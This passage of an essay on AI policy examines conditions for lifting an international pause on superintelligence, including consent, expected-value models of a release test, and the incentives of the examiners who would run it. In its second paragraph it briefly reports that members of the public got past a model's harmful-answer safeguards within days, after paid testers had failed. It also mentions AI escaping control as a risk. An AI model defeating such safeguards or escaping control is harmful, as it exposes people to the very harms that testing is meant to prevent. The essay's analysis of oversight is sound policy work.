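Finke considers two tasks that governments could give a council of experts. The council might estimate the chance of a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years, both with and without the agreement. Governments might not accept the result, because they could weigh unemployment against extinction differently, or be more or less cautious than the experts. Alternatively, the council could judge whether researchers had solved a list of specific problems, similar to the lists of unsolved problems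 in mathematics. Researchers might have to prove that a system will obey certain rules, or explain everything it produces using concepts that people understand.

Solutions to specific problems are easier to check, but they may not make anyone safe. Finke describes a test of a system designed not to give harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours of attempts, no tester got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days, so a council that had certified the system after the first test would have been wrong.

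Public buy-in is no easier to certify. Hardin reports a poll that the institute released with the statement, in which only 5 per cent of Americans supported the current unregulated development of AI. In the same announcement, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". But someone who wants more regulation may still want their country to build superintelligence first. Neither an organisation that campaigns for a prohibition nor an AI company should decide when the public has stopped wanting one.

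An election or a referendum would be better evidence of consent than a poll, but that leaves open whose consent is needed. *The perpetual technological cage*, written by a signatory, argues that superintelligence needs a global consensus, because everyone would share the risk and, without that consensus, only some people would share the benefits. China has no competitive national elections in which its people could give or refuse their consent. Any worldwide test of consent would therefore rely partly on what governments reported about their own citizens.

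One of the two conditions may also be met without the other. Suppose scientists agree that superintelligence would be safe, but 60 per cent of voters don't want it, perhaps because they value human work. Keeping the pause then needs no theory of self-binding, because the current majority wants the pause. Now suppose that 55 per cent of voters want to go ahead, but "strong" buy-in requires 65 per cent. A minority could then keep the pause in place after the danger that justified it had gone. The Ulysses comparison doesn't justify this, because Ulysses was to be bound only until his ship had passed the Sirens.

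In the reverse case, 70 per cent of voters want superintelligence and scientists are still divided. This is closer to the case Ulysses prepared for. If these voters want it only because it is now within reach, the earlier majority has a reason to hold them back. But they may have heard that the risk is about 1 per cent and decided that cures for their families are worth it. Scientists know more than voters about whether the risk is 1 per cent or 20, but not about whether 1 per cent is acceptable. Because the statement says "safely", they have to judge both. Mowshowitz thinks that nobody can ever prove superintelligence safe, and that people can only reduce the risk to a level worth accepting. If he is right, a better clause would have scientists estimate the risk and let voters decide whether to take it.

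### Limits now, conditions later

Finke recommends that governments agree on the limits now and on the conditions for lifting them later. The agreement would last five years, during which its members would set up an organisation to propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social upheaval, and would need the members' approval. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any member could also leave on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events.

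Finke's proposal is modelled on the protection of the ozone layer. In 1985 governments promised to do research without yet limiting any chemicals, and two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke puts the limits first because AI moves much faster than ozone depletion did. Five years under the limits would show how safety research progresses during a pause, which nobody can know now. Because the members must approve the conditions, no government has to accept in advance the verdict of an organisation that doesn't exist yet.

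This is a sensible way to get an agreement that governments might sign, but it leaves the hardest part undone. Finke ranks accuracy above everything else but recommends an option whose accuracy nobody can assess. The arrangement also favours members that want to resume, because a government could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the two-year extension, after which the agreement would presumably end. Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, a deadlock prolongs the pause, which has no end date and continues until both powers agree to change it. Which default is better depends on whether it is worse to release AI wrongly or to hold it back wrongly.

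### What a release test is worth

We can compare these mistakes by extending the earlier example of a risky launch. A society can launch a system in year 1, for a gain of 60 that year and an expected loss of 100 in year 2. It counts everything after the present at half its value. Suppose that, with probability p, research by year 1 shows that the loss would be only 20. Seen from year 0, a launch is then worth 0.5 × (60 − 20) = +20. Otherwise, it is worth −20, as before.

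With no binding, the society launches either way, because in year 1 even the dangerous launch looks like +10. From year 0 this policy is worth 20p − 20(1 − p), or 40p − 20. An absolute ban is worth 0. A ban with a release test is worth

20p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)f

where e is the chance that the test wrongly refuses a safe launch and f is the chance that it wrongly releases a dangerous one. If p is 0.3, e is 0.2 and f is 0.1, no binding is worth −8, the absolute ban 0 and the release test 3.4.

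| Chance of wrongful release (f) | Value of the release test | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8 | Release test |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | Release test |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Release test |
| 0.5 | −2.2 | Absolute ban |
| 1 | −9.2 | Absolute ban |

The absolute ban does better than the test when f is above p(1 − e)/(1 − p), which is about 34 per cent here. In the last row, the test is worse than no binding because it lets through every dangerous launch and still blocks some safe ones. The best choice also depends heavily on p, the probability of good news. If p were only 0.05, the ban would do better once f passed about 4 per cent. If p were above about 0.82, with the original error rates, the society would do best not to bind itself.

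These values are all calculated from the point of view of year 0, which presupposes that the earlier judgement should prevail (premise 5). In year 1 the society counts the gain in full, so it values a launch at +50 if it is safe and +10 if it is not. On that valuation, no binding is worth 22, the release test 12.7 and the absolute ban 0. The earlier and later societies disagree about whether to have any restriction, but both prefer the test to the absolute ban. Even people who cannot settle which judgement should prevail therefore have a good reason to include a release condition.

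Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied the same trade-off in personal saving. A person has reason to keep her options open because she expects to learn more about her needs, but also to restrict them because she expects to be tempted to spend. They found that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Under some conditions, that minimum is the only rule, and she is free to save any amount above it. A ceiling on training compute works the same way, leaving developers free to use any amount below it.

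A commitment with no release condition makes most sense when nobody else can check what the person has learned. If someone locks away her savings and only she knows whether her roof is leaking, a rule that released the money for repairs would give her a reason to invent a leak. A conditional release becomes more attractive once an outsider can inspect the roof. The case for ending an AI pause when a safety test is passed likewise depends on how well inspectors can tell a safe system from a dangerous one.

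*Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected part of the analysis and showed that the best arrangement can include "money-burning", in which someone who claims an urgent need has to waste some money to get at the rest. The waste can be worthwhile because it discourages false claims. A compulsory wait before release could also discourage them, even if nobody learned anything during it, though it would do the most harm to people who were dying.

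Amador and colleagues noted in their 2003 working paper that their analysis also applies to a "paternalistic" planner, such as one who makes schooling compulsory. A calculation could therefore prove that a pause with a release test was the best policy without showing who may impose it or that the people under it had bound themselves.

The possibility of extinction makes such calculations very difficult. An expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If extinction counts as a loss of 100,000, then an expected loss of 100 means a one in 1,000 chance of extinction, and an expected loss of 20 means one in 5,000. The release test would have to distinguish between these two probabilities. Engineers testing an ordinary machine would need about 15,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that it failed less than once in 5,000, and nobody could build superintelligence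 that many times to test it.

No one knows how to choose the figure of 100,000 either. If it were a billion, the one in 5,000 chance would mean an expected loss of 200,000, far more than the gain of 60. If extinction counts as infinitely bad, any chance of wrongful release, however small, is enough to justify the ban. But by the same reasoning, the ban would be unjustified if it made extinction even slightly more likely in some other way, for instance by delaying the defence against an engineered plague.

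A very large loss also changes why a society would need binding. At half weight, the society in the example is tempted only by launches with an expected loss below 120. It would turn down a loss of 200,000 in year 1 without being bound, if it believed the figure. When the possible harm is extinction, people are more likely to launch because they think the risk is tiny than because they are impatient. A release test can help only if they trust the people who run it.

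### A crew with interests of its own

The error rates e and f depend partly on who runs the test. Finke expects companies to put great effort into meeting any release condition, whatever its purpose. They would also have influence over the people who judge the results. Most experts on the largest AI systems have worked for the companies that build them, or could earn far more by doing so. If examiners hope to work for the company whose system they are examining, f will rise.

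Other pressures would raise e. An official who releases a dangerous system will be blamed if anyone survives, but one who refuses a safe system will probably never hear from the people it would have cured, because nobody can identify them. The jobs of inspectors, safety researchers and the body's own managers would also depend on the pause, so even honest staff might keep finding another question that deserves study.

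People outside the body may also want the pause to continue, and some release conditions would make it easy for them to prolong it. If release required a period without serious AI incidents, someone opposed to release could prevent it by causing an incident. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so another malicious incident might not stand out. If release required a single global project that included a particular country, that country could block release by refusing to join.

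Scher and colleagues would put a technical body under a director-general. The council of the United States and China would appoint the director for four years, could reappoint them once and could dismiss them at any time. Its members would also fund the body. The director would therefore find it hard to defy both governments, but one who wanted a second term would have to avoid offending either. If one government wanted release from the pause and the other did not, the director's safest course would be to call for more research.

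Some of these pressures can be reduced. Inspectors could be guaranteed several years' pay after the pause ends and be barred from working for AI companies for the same period. Directors could serve a single term. The body could be required to publish its reasons for each refusal, with an estimate of what the delay would cost, and each refusal could lapse after two years unless the body gave new reasons. One team could try to show that a system was dangerous, and another that a refusal was unjustified, before judges who belonged to neither team.

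Even with all this, the examiners would lack two advantages that Odysseus's crew had. The crew had wax in their ears, so the Sirens could not sway them, whereas examiners have to listen closely to the case for the system they are judging. The crew also wanted to get home, so they had a reason to keep rowing past the island, but some of the people who certify the end of an AI pause would lose their jobs when it ended.
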